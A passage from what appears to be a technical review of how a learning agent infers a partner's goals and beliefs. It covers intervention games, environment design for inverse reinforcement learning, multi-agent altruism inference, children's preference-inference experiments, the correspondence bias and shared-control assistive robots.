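β × (γε̂ + γ²λ) × (r(L) − r(R)),

or about 4 when L is the good state. When the learner ignores the partner, they are −0.9. The difference depends only on β, γ, λ and the reward, so it reveals the goal, and the learner can then work out ε̂. This doesn't remove the need for an assumption about beliefs. If the partner also had the learner's effect backwards, the mirror-image explanation would fit again.

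Inferring beliefs and rewards jointly is even harder when several agents' rewards are unknown. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring each agent's reward from recordings of social behaviour, estimates the agents' beliefs first and leaves joint inference to future work.

### Bringing beliefs closer together

The learner can also try to correct a false belief instead of working around it. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies a machine that proposes each action and a human who can override it for a small penalty. In one simulation, the machine knows the reward, while the human underestimates how well actions work and even believes that diagonal moves always fail. The machine inferred this belief from the overrides in about ten steps. It then found situations where the human would let it move diagonally,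 and the pair did better than the human alone.

Correcting a wrong belief can be not worth the effort. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a rover that has to collect good rocks and can test them from a distance. The machine correctly thinks the sensor is reliable, but the human doesn't. Suppose the sensor is right 95% of the time, but the human thinks it is right only 55% of the time. If both start out 50% sure that a rock is good, one "good" reading makes the machine 95% sure and the human 55% sure. Getting the human to 95% takes 15 more "good" readings than "bad" ones, and it may be quicker to drive to every rock.

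They also prove when the two sets of beliefs about the present state must come closer. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the human's belief from the machine's, and D′ its expected value after the next observation. Then

D′ ≤ (1 − α)D + 3w√e − (wD / (√2 log(1/m)))².

Here α measures how weakly the environment's state depends on its previous state, w is how informative observations are (from 0 to 1), e is how badly the human misjudges the sensor, and m is the smallest probability that either agent assigns to any state. Weaker dependence on the previous state and more informative observations bring the agents' beliefs closer together, but the human's misreading of the observations pushes them apart.

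The guarantee is weak when the effects of past events on the environment never fade, as with the rocks. D can't exceed log(1/m), so the last term can outweigh the middle one only if e is below w²/36, which is at most 0.028. In the sensor example e is about 0.41, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the human will be persuaded, although repeated readings would eventually persuade them.

The theorem also assumes that both agents know the transition probabilities, so it doesn't cover false beliefs about influence. A partner could correct those by watching what follows its actions, but this is slow if its influence is small. In the two-state example with a coin-tossing learner, a partner trying to tell whether its influence is 0.1 or −0.1 needs about 230 steps to reach an expected 99-to-1 likelihood ratio in favour of the truth. If the values are 0.01 and −0.01, it needs about 23,000. The learner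 can help by acting predictably, which makes the partner's effect easier to see. If λ is 0.6 and the learner always plays +1, the partner needs about 150 steps instead of 230.

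## Simulated experiments

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the partner's reward and can therefore measure exactly how much a learner loses by inferring it incorrectly. The experimenter also has to decide how the partner behaves, which is harder to get right.

### A driver who can take over

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested their planning method on two *intervention games*. In each, the learner controls a system, and a human partner can either do nothing or accept a penalty to override the learner's action. Both know the reward, but the human has a wrong model of the environment. Each game lasts 100 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

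One game simulates a highway on which faster lanes have a higher risk of an accident. The human overestimates this risk, by a factor of 25 in the standard setting, and so prefers a lane that is too slow. In the other game, the pair looks for food on a 5 × 5 grid while maintaining a shelter that may collapse. The human overestimates the chance of mishaps, especially for diagonal moves.

The simulations compared three kinds of learner. An informed learner knows the human's model and plans around it. A naive learner assumes the human's model is correct. A conforming learner adopts the human's mistaken model, which has the same result as never overriding the human. In both games, the informed learner did considerably better than the other two. When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive learner did even worse than the conforming one.

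An example with three lanes shows how this can happen.

| Lane | True value per step | Value according to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose overriding reduces the pair's reward by 0.15 per step. The naive learner chooses the fast lane. The human overrides it and drives in the slow lane, because 0.6 − 0.15 is more than 0.3, so the pair earns 0.45. The conforming learner chooses the slow lane itself, so the human has nothing to override and the pair earns 0.6. The informed learner chooses the middle lane. The human thinks this lane is worth 0.5, more than the 0.45 from overriding, so the human does not override and the pair earns 0.8.

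The informed learner can do slightly better still by randomizing its choice. If it picks the fast lane just under a quarter of the time and the middle lane otherwise, the human still has no reason to intervene, and the pair earns almost 0.85. Randomized policies also did slightly better than deterministic ones in the simulations.

As the cost of intervening rose, every learner except the conforming one came closer to the joint optimum. In the example, when the cost is above 0.3, the human tolerates even the fast lane, so the naive learner's pair earns 1. The conforming learner stays in the slow lane whatever the cost. But raising the cost can reduce what the pair earns if the human still intervenes. The naive learner's pair earns 0.55 when intervening costs 0.05, but only 0.45 when it costs 0.15. The highway results don't isolate this effect, because a single parameter set both the cost of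 intervening and the cost of driving slowly.

Neither agent's influence changed in these experiments. The human can choose any action the learner could have chosen, so the two have the same influence by the 2017 definition, whatever the cost of overriding. The cost only changes how often the human overrides.

### A partner of unknown type

In the gathering game of Ghosh and colleagues, the learner and a partner of unknown type move around a 5 × 5 grid with two kinds of fruit, which stay in fixed places and never run out. The partner's type consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, one for the value of each kind of fruit. The learner should collect what the partner values and keep out of its way, since the penalty is 5 for entering the partner's cell and 2 for entering a neighbouring cell.

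Ghosh and colleagues tested each of 441 types in ten runs. After every 500-step episode, the learner used IRL to update its estimate of the two values. One version of the learner then switched to the policy it had prepared for the most similar type, and another used a neural network that took the estimate as an input. They compared both versions with the best response to a randomly guessed type, the fixed policy with the best worst-case performance and the fixed policy with the best average performance.

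In the worst case over all types, both adaptive learners did much better than the three comparison policies. The two fixed policies avoided both the fruit and the partner, so they didn't help even when both fruits were valuable. However, by episode 1,000 the learner had seen half a million of its partner's actions, far more than a person would usually supply.

The learner also did well when different types of partner behaved alike and its estimates were poor, partly because of the game's design. Both agents move in the same way and look for the same fruit, so if two types of partner avoid both fruits, the learner should avoid both fruits too, and it doesn't need to know how much the partner dislikes each one. In the two-state example with a powerless partner, however, the learner may need to act differently for partners that behave identically.

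The partner's influence is the same for every type. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a random neighbouring cell, so away from the walls the influence is 1.6. But the partner influences only its own position. It also plans as if it were alone, so the learner can't create informative situations for it. The experiment therefore tests ordinary IRL with a capable expert, combined with a learner that acts on the result.

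### The Maze-Maker and the random problems

In their main test, Kleine Büning and colleagues placed a cart in a 7 × 7 grid. At every step, the learner unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the partner tries to push the cart in one of four directions. The grid contains three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, which disappear once the cart reaches them. The state consists of the cart's cell and the remaining rewards, so there are 49 × 8 = 392 states. A second set of tests used randomly generated problems with 200 states and four actions for each agent. The discount factor γ was 0.9 in both.

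In some of these simulations, the learner knew the reward, and only the partner's mistakes made planning difficult. For each state, the planning method stores the reward the pair will actually get from there and the reward the partner expects when it plans as though it will never err. Kleine Büning and colleagues compared this method with playing the learner's half of the joint optimum. With a Boltzmann-rational partner, the method's advantage was largest when β was low and almost disappeared when β was 20. The method also did better than the joint optimum with a partner that usually plays its best action but picks one at random with some probability q.

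Changing q amounts to changing the partner's influence, although Kleine Büning and colleagues don't present it this way. A change in the partner's intended action makes a difference only with probability 1 − q, so the influence of its intended actions is 1 − q times the original. The partner still plans as if it had its full influence, so these simulations show what happens when a partner has less influence than it believes, but only for a learner that already knows the reward.

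In the main experiments, the learner did not know the reward. With an optimal partner, it saw the partner's complete reply to each commitment and used the algorithm that picks a feasible reward with random weights. The baseline learner did ordinary IRL in one fixed environment. It saw the reply to a single, randomly chosen commitment and applied Ng and Russell's maximum-margin method. Within a few episodes, the interactive learner had clearly lower regret per episode in both the maze and the random problems, averaged over five runs.

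In the experiments with a Boltzmann-rational partner, β was 10, and the learner had to infer it along with the reward. The learner saw only one trajectory per episode, about ten steps long on average. The comparison learner also received more trajectories over time, but all of them came from the environment induced by the initial commitment. Its estimates improved with more data, but the interactive learner's estimates improved much more. These results are averages over ten runs.

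Both comparisons favour varied environments over a fixed one. They don't show that the learner chose its environments well, because neither included a learner that varied its commitments at random. Kleine Büning and colleagues credit their results to intelligent probing, but both learners committed to the policy that looked best under their current estimate, so any information they gained from the change of environment was a by-product.

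Five or ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If a method works in all five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, or 26% if it works in all ten, at the 95% confidence level. This matters because the algorithm for optimal partners can get stuck, as it does in the corridor when it never tries tossing a coin.

None of these inference experiments shows how the results depend on the partner's influence. In the maze, a push succeeds 80% of the time, which fixes the partner's influence at about 1.6. For the random problems, Kleine Büning and colleagues restricted how much each agent could influence the transitions, but they don't report the limits or any comparison of different limits.

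A direct test would lower the partner's influence in steps and record the learner's regret at each one. If the two-state example generalizes, regret would rise steeply as influence fell with a Boltzmann-rational partner, but with an optimal partner it would hardly change until influence reached zero.

### Choosing environments by expected regret

Kleine Buening and colleagues' work on environment design includes the comparison missing from the Maze-Maker experiments. Their learner only observes. In each round, it picks an environment, watches an expert act there, and updates its probabilities for the candidate rewards.

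To choose an environment T, the learner asks how much it would lose there by not knowing the reward. It considers a single policy π and calculates

average over rewards R of [best value for R in T − value of π for R in T].

It finds the policy that minimizes this average loss, called the *Bayesian regret*. Then it picks the environment in which this minimum is largest.

Suppose the learner can open both doors of the corridor and thinks the reward of 1 is equally likely to be on the left or on the right. With both doors open, reaching the end with the reward is worth 0.878, but any single policy loses half of that on average, so the regret is 0.439. With only the right-hand door open, the learner loses nothing by always pushing right, because no policy can reach a reward on the left. The rule therefore opens both doors, and an optimal expert's first push then shows where the reward is.

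The rule also avoids environments in which the expert has no influence, because all policies earn the same reward there and the regret is zero. This suits a learner that only observes, but the calculation doesn't include what a learner that can also act could lose.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first illustrate the method in a small maze with three goals and several strips of lava. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes, the learner located all three goals and the lava. A learner that always used the same maze found only the nearest goal. Random mazes did not reveal all the goals either, and some blocked the expert's way to every goal. In another layout, eight random mazes still did not reveal all three goals.

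In random problems with 50 states, the method had a lower average loss over five runs than random choice or a fixed environment throughout ten rounds. It did slightly better than the fixed-environment learner even when both were tested in that environment.

For larger tasks, the learner can't calculate a probability for every reward, so it uses the separate estimates from the environments it has seen. The tests used a maze with continuous movement and several simulated robots whose body features and gravity varied. Every learner saw 50 demonstrations in total. The table gives the performance, with standard errors, of new policies trained on the inferred rewards in ten unfamiliar environments. A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

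| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |

In the last two tasks, choosing environments at random did at least as well as choosing them by regret, and both did much better than a fixed environment, so the benefit came from varying the environment. In the other two tasks, choosing them by regret seems to have helped as well, although the results come from only five runs for the maze and ten for the robots.

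Copying the expert's behaviour sometimes worked better than inferring a reward. On the swimmer, two copying methods scored 110 and 130. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the copying methods scored around 70, while all three reward-inference methods did worse than a random policy.

In one of the 20 environments available in the continuous maze, the agent can't move at all, so every policy has the same result. The regret rule consistently avoided this environment in five runs, whereas random selection, which picks nine of the 19 environments besides the standard one, would include it 47% of the time. The experiment compares normal influence with none, but nothing in between, and it tests the choice of environment rather than the quality of the inference.

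### Several agents with different rewards

So far the partner has acted on a single reward, which the learner shares. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) consider agents that care about one another to different degrees. Each agent's total reward is its own *intrinsic* reward plus its altruism level times the average intrinsic reward of the others. An agent with an altruism level of 0 is selfish, one with a level of 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and one with a negative level wants the others to do badly.

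A cook who keeps passing onions to a colleague may enjoy passing onions or may want the colleague to finish a dish. If the cook stops when working with someone who doesn't care about dishes, altruism is the better explanation. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore observe the same agents in different groups, which serves the same purpose as a new commitment.

The experiments used random games with three players and 512 states. The players were drawn from four agents, which makes four possible trios, and all methods received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. Errors in the estimated altruism levels are averaged over ten runs and scaled so that random guessing has an error of 1. The main method had an error of 0.024 with data from all four trios and 0.352 with data from a single trio. An existing method had an error of 0.855.

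Regrouping mattered much less for another of their methods, whose error was 0.040 with four trios and 0.059 with one. This method assumes that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium, which is how the simulation generated their behaviour. It therefore had an accurate model of the agents, an advantage it might not have with people. It was also less reliable in games with four players.

A simulated kitchen experiment shows what can happen when a learner acts on a wrong estimate of another agent's rewards. Three slightly hostile cooks worked in pairs, and each method inferred their intrinsic rewards from 1,000 recordings. An AI agent with an adjustable altruism level then replaced one cook. When Villin and Dimitrakakis used recordings of all three pairs, the remaining cook did almost as well as with an AI that knew the true rewards. The error in the cook's expected reward was 0.025, compared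 with 0.330 when the recordings came from one pair. With the existing method, raising the AI's altruism level did not help the cook and sometimes left the cook worse off. Results are averaged over five runs.

The experiments varied the groups but not how much each agent could influence the environment. Under the definition of altruism used in the experiments, that influence would matter a great deal, because each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action, so one agent can help another only by changing the state. If an agent has no influence, its altruism level does not affect its choices, so regrouping the agents cannot reveal that level.

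Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, study a leader that knows its own reward and needs the follower's reward only to predict the follower's reply. The leader improves its policy in small steps, estimating at each step how a policy change would affect its expected reward, both directly and through the follower's reply. As with the staircase light, several rewards may fit the follower's present behaviour but predict different replies to a new policy, so the leader may step in the wrong direction.

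The leader's steps help to solve this problem because each one puts the follower in a slightly different environment. Kusaka and colleagues combine the estimates from all these environments and discard the combinations of features that the observations barely constrain. In discrete and continuous tasks, the resulting steps pointed in similar directions to the steps of a leader that knew the follower's reward, and the two leaders performed comparably. The leader that had to infer the reward sometimes did better, because discarding those combinations kept its steps from becoming too large and helped it avoid poor solutions that trapped the informed leader.

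The paper's main comparison is between leaders that do and don't know the follower's reward, not between followers with more and less influence. But its formula implies that when the follower has no influence, the leader loses nothing by not knowing the follower's reward, unlike a learner that shares its partner's reward. The follower's reward enters the calculation only through changes in the follower's reply. If the follower can't affect the next state, the leader's control over the transitions doesn't change which action the follower prefers, so this part of the calculation is zero.

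### Invented partners and recorded behaviour

A program generated the partner's behaviour in all these simulations, often with the same formula that the learner used to interpret it. For example, the Boltzmann-rational partner in the Maze-Maker chose exactly as the learner assumed, except that the learner didn't know β. Success in such a test shows that a method can recover the reward if people choose in this way, but not that they do, or that a person could take in a complete commitment before acting. Villin and Dimitrakakis relax the assumption about behaviour in their main method, but acknowledge that their measures of near-optimal play may not capture human irrationality.

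Using recordings of real behaviour avoids inventing partners, but the true reward is then unknown. *MA-UITD* (October 2026) reports tests with both simulated partners and real recordings. Its method needs only a fixed set of recordings, not a model of the environment. It assumes that each agent predicts the others' actions accurately, and it averages over those actions to calculate the value of the agent's own choices.

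The simulated tests covered a cooperative game, a competitive game and a mixed-motive game, with three training runs for each. In the mixed-motive game, two agents could collect private gems worth 1 or cooperate to collect a gem worth 6. When the agents chose among nine directions, policies from the new method earned 2.95 on average, compared with 3.58 for the experts and 2.59 and 0.52 for two older methods. When movement was continuous, the correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.83 in the cooperative game but 0.34 for the adversary in the competitive game. The tests compared games and methods but did not compare different degrees of influence.

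The real recordings came from five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The leaders' inferred reward depended mainly on their own location, while the followers' rose sharply when the two mice were close together. At one short distance, the difference between leaders and followers was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but five pairs are a small sample.

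The followers may not have valued closeness for its own sake. The method described each mouse's reward as the sum of one term for its own position, one for the other mouse's position and one for the distance between them. Such a sum can't fully express a reward for both mice being in the same zone. A mouse that cared only about the food and thought it had little influence over where its partner went would also have a good reason to stay close. An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing how much each mouse's choice of zone affects where the pair gets fed.

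## Studies of how people infer goals from constrained actions

The simulated learners calculate how much evidence each of their partner's actions provides. Psychologists have tested whether people similarly adjust their inferences when they watch someone who has little choice. Roboticists have put people in the partner's role and studied how they act while a machine tries to work out what they want.

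### No alternative and no effect

Most of the psychology experiments limit which actions a person can choose, rather than what those actions achieve. A child who can reach only one toy, for example, has no alternative. An office worker with a disconnected thermostat can choose any setting, but the temperature will be the same.

Neither the child's action nor the worker's reveals which outcome they prefer. The child would take the only toy regardless of preference, and a Boltzmann-rational worker who knows that the dial does nothing sets it at random. A person with only one action has zero influence under the L1 definition, because there is no second action to compare with the first.

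But the child takes the same toy every time, which looks like a strong preference, while the worker's random settings look like indifference. An observer who ignores the situation will therefore infer too much from the child's behaviour and conclude that the worker doesn't care about the temperature.

### Choices from boxes of toys

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, varied how many alternatives a squirrel puppet had. Three- and four-year-olds watched the puppet take five toys of one type, such as red discs, from a box that held either only red discs or a mixture of red discs and blue flowers. The experimenter then offered the child a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked which one the puppet liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

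*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) reports the children's average answers and fits them with a choice model much like the Boltzmann-rational one. The last column of the table illustrates such a model by showing how strongly five red discs in a row favour "Squirrel likes red discs" over "Squirrel doesn't care", if liking them makes Squirrel five times as likely to pick any given disc as any given flower.

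| Red discs in the box | Times children chose the red disc, out of 2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 13 |
| 18% | 1.67 | 208 |

The children inferred more when Squirrel had more alternatives, as the model predicts. When Squirrel had no alternatives, they still chose the red disc slightly more often than the 0.67 times expected from guessing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought Squirrel was free to leave the toys in the box. If so, the bias should disappear when Squirrel clearly has to take something.

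Toddlers also seem to consider the alternatives. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, children aged 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of a type that made up either 18% or 82% of a box. The adult played happily with the toys both times, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when the type was scarce. In the model above, the likelihood ratio for the 82% box is only about 2.

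### When the other toy is out of reach

Pesowski, Denison and Friedman (2016), in *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, gave children much less to go on. In their stories, someone took the worse of two toys. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to think that the person preferred this toy if the person took it than if the person took neither. From the age of five, children were less likely to infer this preference when a physical obstacle kept the person from the better toy. (The published abstract accidentally words this result the other way round.)

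When inferring a person's goal, five- and six-year-olds considered physical obstacles and ownership but had trouble with constraints on what the person knew. Adults considered physical obstacles and missing knowledge, but ownership did not affect their answers. The children's difficulty matters for reward inference because someone who doesn't know which key opens a toy box may leave the better toy inside even while holding the right key.

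Later experiments suggest that children often fail to allow for even simple physical constraints. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *How barriers become invisible*, told 133 children aged 5 to 12 about three girls, each on her first day at a different school. A teacher told each girl to pick a toy. In one version each girl was too small to reach the second toy, and in another there was no second toy on the shelf. The children were asked whether the girl preferred the toy she took to the other one, and why. An answer counted as correct only if the child declined to infer a preference and mentioned the constraint.

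When the second toy was out of reach, 38% of children answered correctly about the first girl and only 11% about the third. When there was no second toy, 27% answered correctly both times. The children understood the stories, since they passed 99% of the checks on which toys the girl could get. Requiring children to mention the constraint made the test strict, but the overall pattern was the same without this requirement. These results fit poorly with the suggestion by Lucas and colleagues, because the girls had to take something and most children still didn't give the correct answer.

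Children were better at judging what the third girl liked if the first two had been able to reach both toys. Statistically, this shouldn't help, because the first two girls' choices aren't evidence of what the third likes. It may have helped by drawing attention to the constraint. Amemiya and colleagues argue that people stop noticing constraints that never change, so someone who has watched a partner in only one environment may be especially likely to misjudge what the partner wants.

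Prior expectations also affect these inferences. In *Stereotypes Decrease Children’s Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice*, most of the 246 participants, aged 5 to 10, attributed a preference to someone whose choice was constrained if the choice matched a gender stereotype, such as a girl playing with a doll. They may not have treated the choice as evidence, because a child who already believes that girls like dolls would say that this girl likes dolls even after correctly ignoring what she did.

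### Opinions that someone else assigned

The best-known evidence that adults neglect constraints is in Jones and Harris's *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967). In their first experiment, 51 students read a short exam essay for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. Some students learned that the writer had chosen the side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. All the students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

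Readers rated writers who chose to defend Castro at 59.6 on average, and those who chose to criticise him at 17.4. When the essays were assigned, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9, so half of the gap remained. The two averages for assigned essays should have been the same if an assigned essay carried no evidence.

A second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essays as drafts for a college debate. A third, with 121 students, used recorded speeches by a supposed Northerner or Southerner for or against racial segregation. The speaker had received a list of arguments to draw on. The results were very similar.

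| Topic | Gap when the speaker chose the side | Gap when someone assigned it | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam essay | 42.2 | 21.2 | 50% |
| Castro, debate draft | 34.8 | 17.6 | 51% |
| Segregation, Northern speaker | 52.4 | 29.8 | 57% |
| Segregation, Southern speaker | 51.9 | 25.3 | 49% |

In the first experiment, readers' ratings varied much more for assigned pro-Castro essays than for freely chosen ones, with standard deviations of about 12 points and 4 points. Jones and Harris suggest that some readers almost completely ignored the assigned essay, while others largely took it at face value.

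*The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines the bias as inferring someone's lasting characteristics from behaviour that the situation can fully explain. It proposes four causes: people may be unaware of the situation, have unrealistic expectations about its effects, see the behaviour as more extreme than it is, or correct their first impression too little. Lack of awareness is an unlikely explanation for the bias in the debate experiment, because readers of an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the writer's freedom at only about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

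Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, question whether readers were mistaken to infer that someone assigned to write a pro-Castro essay supported him. They argue that unbiased probabilistic reasoning can also produce the classic results. For example, a writer who hated Castro might have refused to defend him, so handing in the essay is weak evidence of support.

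Refusals could explain the whole effect only if most writers who disagreed with their assigned side refused to write the essay. Suppose that a freely chosen essay fully reveals the writer's attitude, and that readers of an assigned essay average over the possible attitudes. To produce the ratings in the first experiment, writers who agreed with the assigned side would have to comply about 3.4 times as often as those who disagreed, so at least 70% of those who disagreed would have to refuse. That is hard to believe of students in an exam, and Jones and Harris thought that their own participants would have complied.

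A better defence of the readers is that writers still chose their own arguments and wording, and someone who believes in a cause may argue for it more convincingly. Jones and Harris expected that a speech someone had merely been given and read aloud would reveal little or nothing about their views. Assigned essays therefore don't cleanly test the rule that an action without alternatives carries no evidence, and the experiments don't establish how much a careful reader should have inferred.

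Another of the readers' judgments in the debate experiment is harder to defend. Some writers were told to attack Castro but wrote a balanced essay, which suggests that they had some sympathy for him. Readers rated them at about 40.5 on average, almost the same as the 41.3 they gave to writers who had followed instructions to defend him.

### Actions that would have achieved nothing

Few experiments test whether observers take into account that an agent's actions have little effect. Part of *Emphasizing others’ persistence can promote unwarranted social inferences in children and adults* (Amemiya, Heyman and Walker, 2023) comes close to testing this, although its purpose was to study stories about persistence.

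Some participants first heard about two girls who wanted a better toy from a high shelf. In one version, each girl jumped three times and got it, and in another, each jumped three times and failed. Other participants heard stories without any jumping. Everyone then heard about Cody, who took a plain yellow ball within her reach and didn't try for the multicoloured ball on the high shelf. They judged whether Cody liked the yellow ball more.

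| Participants | Said yes after stories with jumping | Said yes after stories without jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 124 children aged 5 to 12 | 61–71% | 23–42% |
| 135 adults | 46–53% | 6–9% |
| 120 adults, with the better ball in a locked box | 47–67% | 13–20% |

The fact that Cody didn't jump is some evidence that she didn't care much about the better ball, but only if jumping works. If jumping never works, she would end up with the yellow ball either way. Participants should therefore have inferred less after hearing about failed jumps than after hearing about successful ones, but there was no significant difference in any of the three groups.

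The children noticed that the better ball was easier to get after the stories of success. But how hard participants thought the ball was to get didn't predict whether they inferred a preference. With about 30 people hearing each version, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it provides no evidence that observers discount an action, or a failure to act, because it would have had no effect.

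A cleaner test could build on the design of Doan, Friedman and Denison's *Can preschoolers use probability to infer others' desires?* They told sixty three-year-olds about two characters, one who went to a gumball machine with mostly red gumballs and one whose machine had mostly purple ones. Both characters got a red gumball, and some of the children had to say which character had wanted one.

An experimenter could vary the character's influence in this design by changing how similar the machines are, while leaving the character free to choose between them. The choice changes the chance of a red gumball by 0.8 if one machine is 90% red and the other 10%, but by only 0.1 if they are 55% and 45% red. With β at 10 and a red gumball worth 1 more than a purple one, a Boltzmann-rational character who wants red picks the redder machine 99.97% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.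 Observers should therefore infer much less from the second choice, unless they expect people to choose perfectly.

### A robot that chooses the controls

Studies of assistive robots show how real people behave when a learner tries to make their actions more informative. A person with a severe motor impairment may have to steer a robot arm with a joystick or a few switches. These can't control every direction of movement at once, so the user switches between *control modes*, each covering some of the directions.

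Some control modes make the user's goal easier to infer than others. If two cups stand side by side, an observer can tell which one the user wants from the arm's left-right movement, but not from its up-down movement. In *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation*, Gopinath and Argall introduced an algorithm that picks the mode in which the user's commands should best distinguish between the possible goals. Restricting the user to that mode makes their actions more informative, because it leaves them with only the choices that depend on the goal.

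*Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) tested the idea with eight people. They used either a joystick or three switches in a headrest to make a robot arm reach for one of five objects, or pour out a cup and put it down. In some trials they changed control modes only by hand. In others they could also press a button to let the robot choose the mode, and had to do so at least once.

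In both conditions the robot combined the user's command with its own:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command.

The robot's share of control, α, rose with its confidence in the most likely goal, up to a maximum of 0.7. With five objects on the table, the robot started helping once it gave one object a probability above 24%, and it reached its maximum share at 28%. A user's influence on the arm could shrink quickly while the robot was still far from certain which object the user wanted.

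With the headrest switches, participants pressed significantly fewer buttons when the robot could choose the mode. With the joystick, they changed modes by hand less often, but the extra presses to ask for help offset this reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. Participants completed 148 of 160 trials with the robot's mode selection and 94 of 96 without it, so there is no sign that it made them more successful.

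These results don't establish that the chosen modes helped the robot infer goals. The robot's average share of control, which depended on its confidence, was 0.27 with mode selection and 0.25 without, and the difference was not significant. The study also had only eight participants, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

The participants didn't always cooperate with the robot's attempt to learn, either. Gopinath and Argall had told them that the robot would choose a mode that helped it work out their goal, but some participants sometimes left that mode immediately, without giving a command in it, so the robot learned nothing from its choice. They also differed widely in how often they asked for the robot's choice, although most requests came early in a trial, when information about the goal is most useful. Unlike a theoretical partner, who responds to whatever environment the learner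 creates, these users could undo the robot's choice by pressing a button.

### When the assistant does most of the work

The robot's share averaged about a quarter, so the users still did most of the steering. It is hard to find studies that deliberately reduce people's share of control and measure how carefully they then act. A central assumption about weak partners, that people choose more randomly when their choices matter less, is therefore largely untested.

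In the two-state example, suppose ε is 0.5 and β is 10, and an assistant replaces the partner's action with a random one with probability α. The partner's log-odds of choosing the better action should then fall from 4.5 to 4.5 × (1 − α).

| α | Better action, if the partner knows its share | Better action, if it believes it has full control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.7 | 79.4% | 98.9% |
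| 0.9 | 61.1% | 98.9% |

People might match neither column. As their direct control shrinks, they may act more deliberately if they want the assistant to understand them, because their actions then matter mainly as signals. They may instead give up if they feel that the assistant ignores them. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by varying α, telling only half the participants its value, and asking everyone how much control they think they have.
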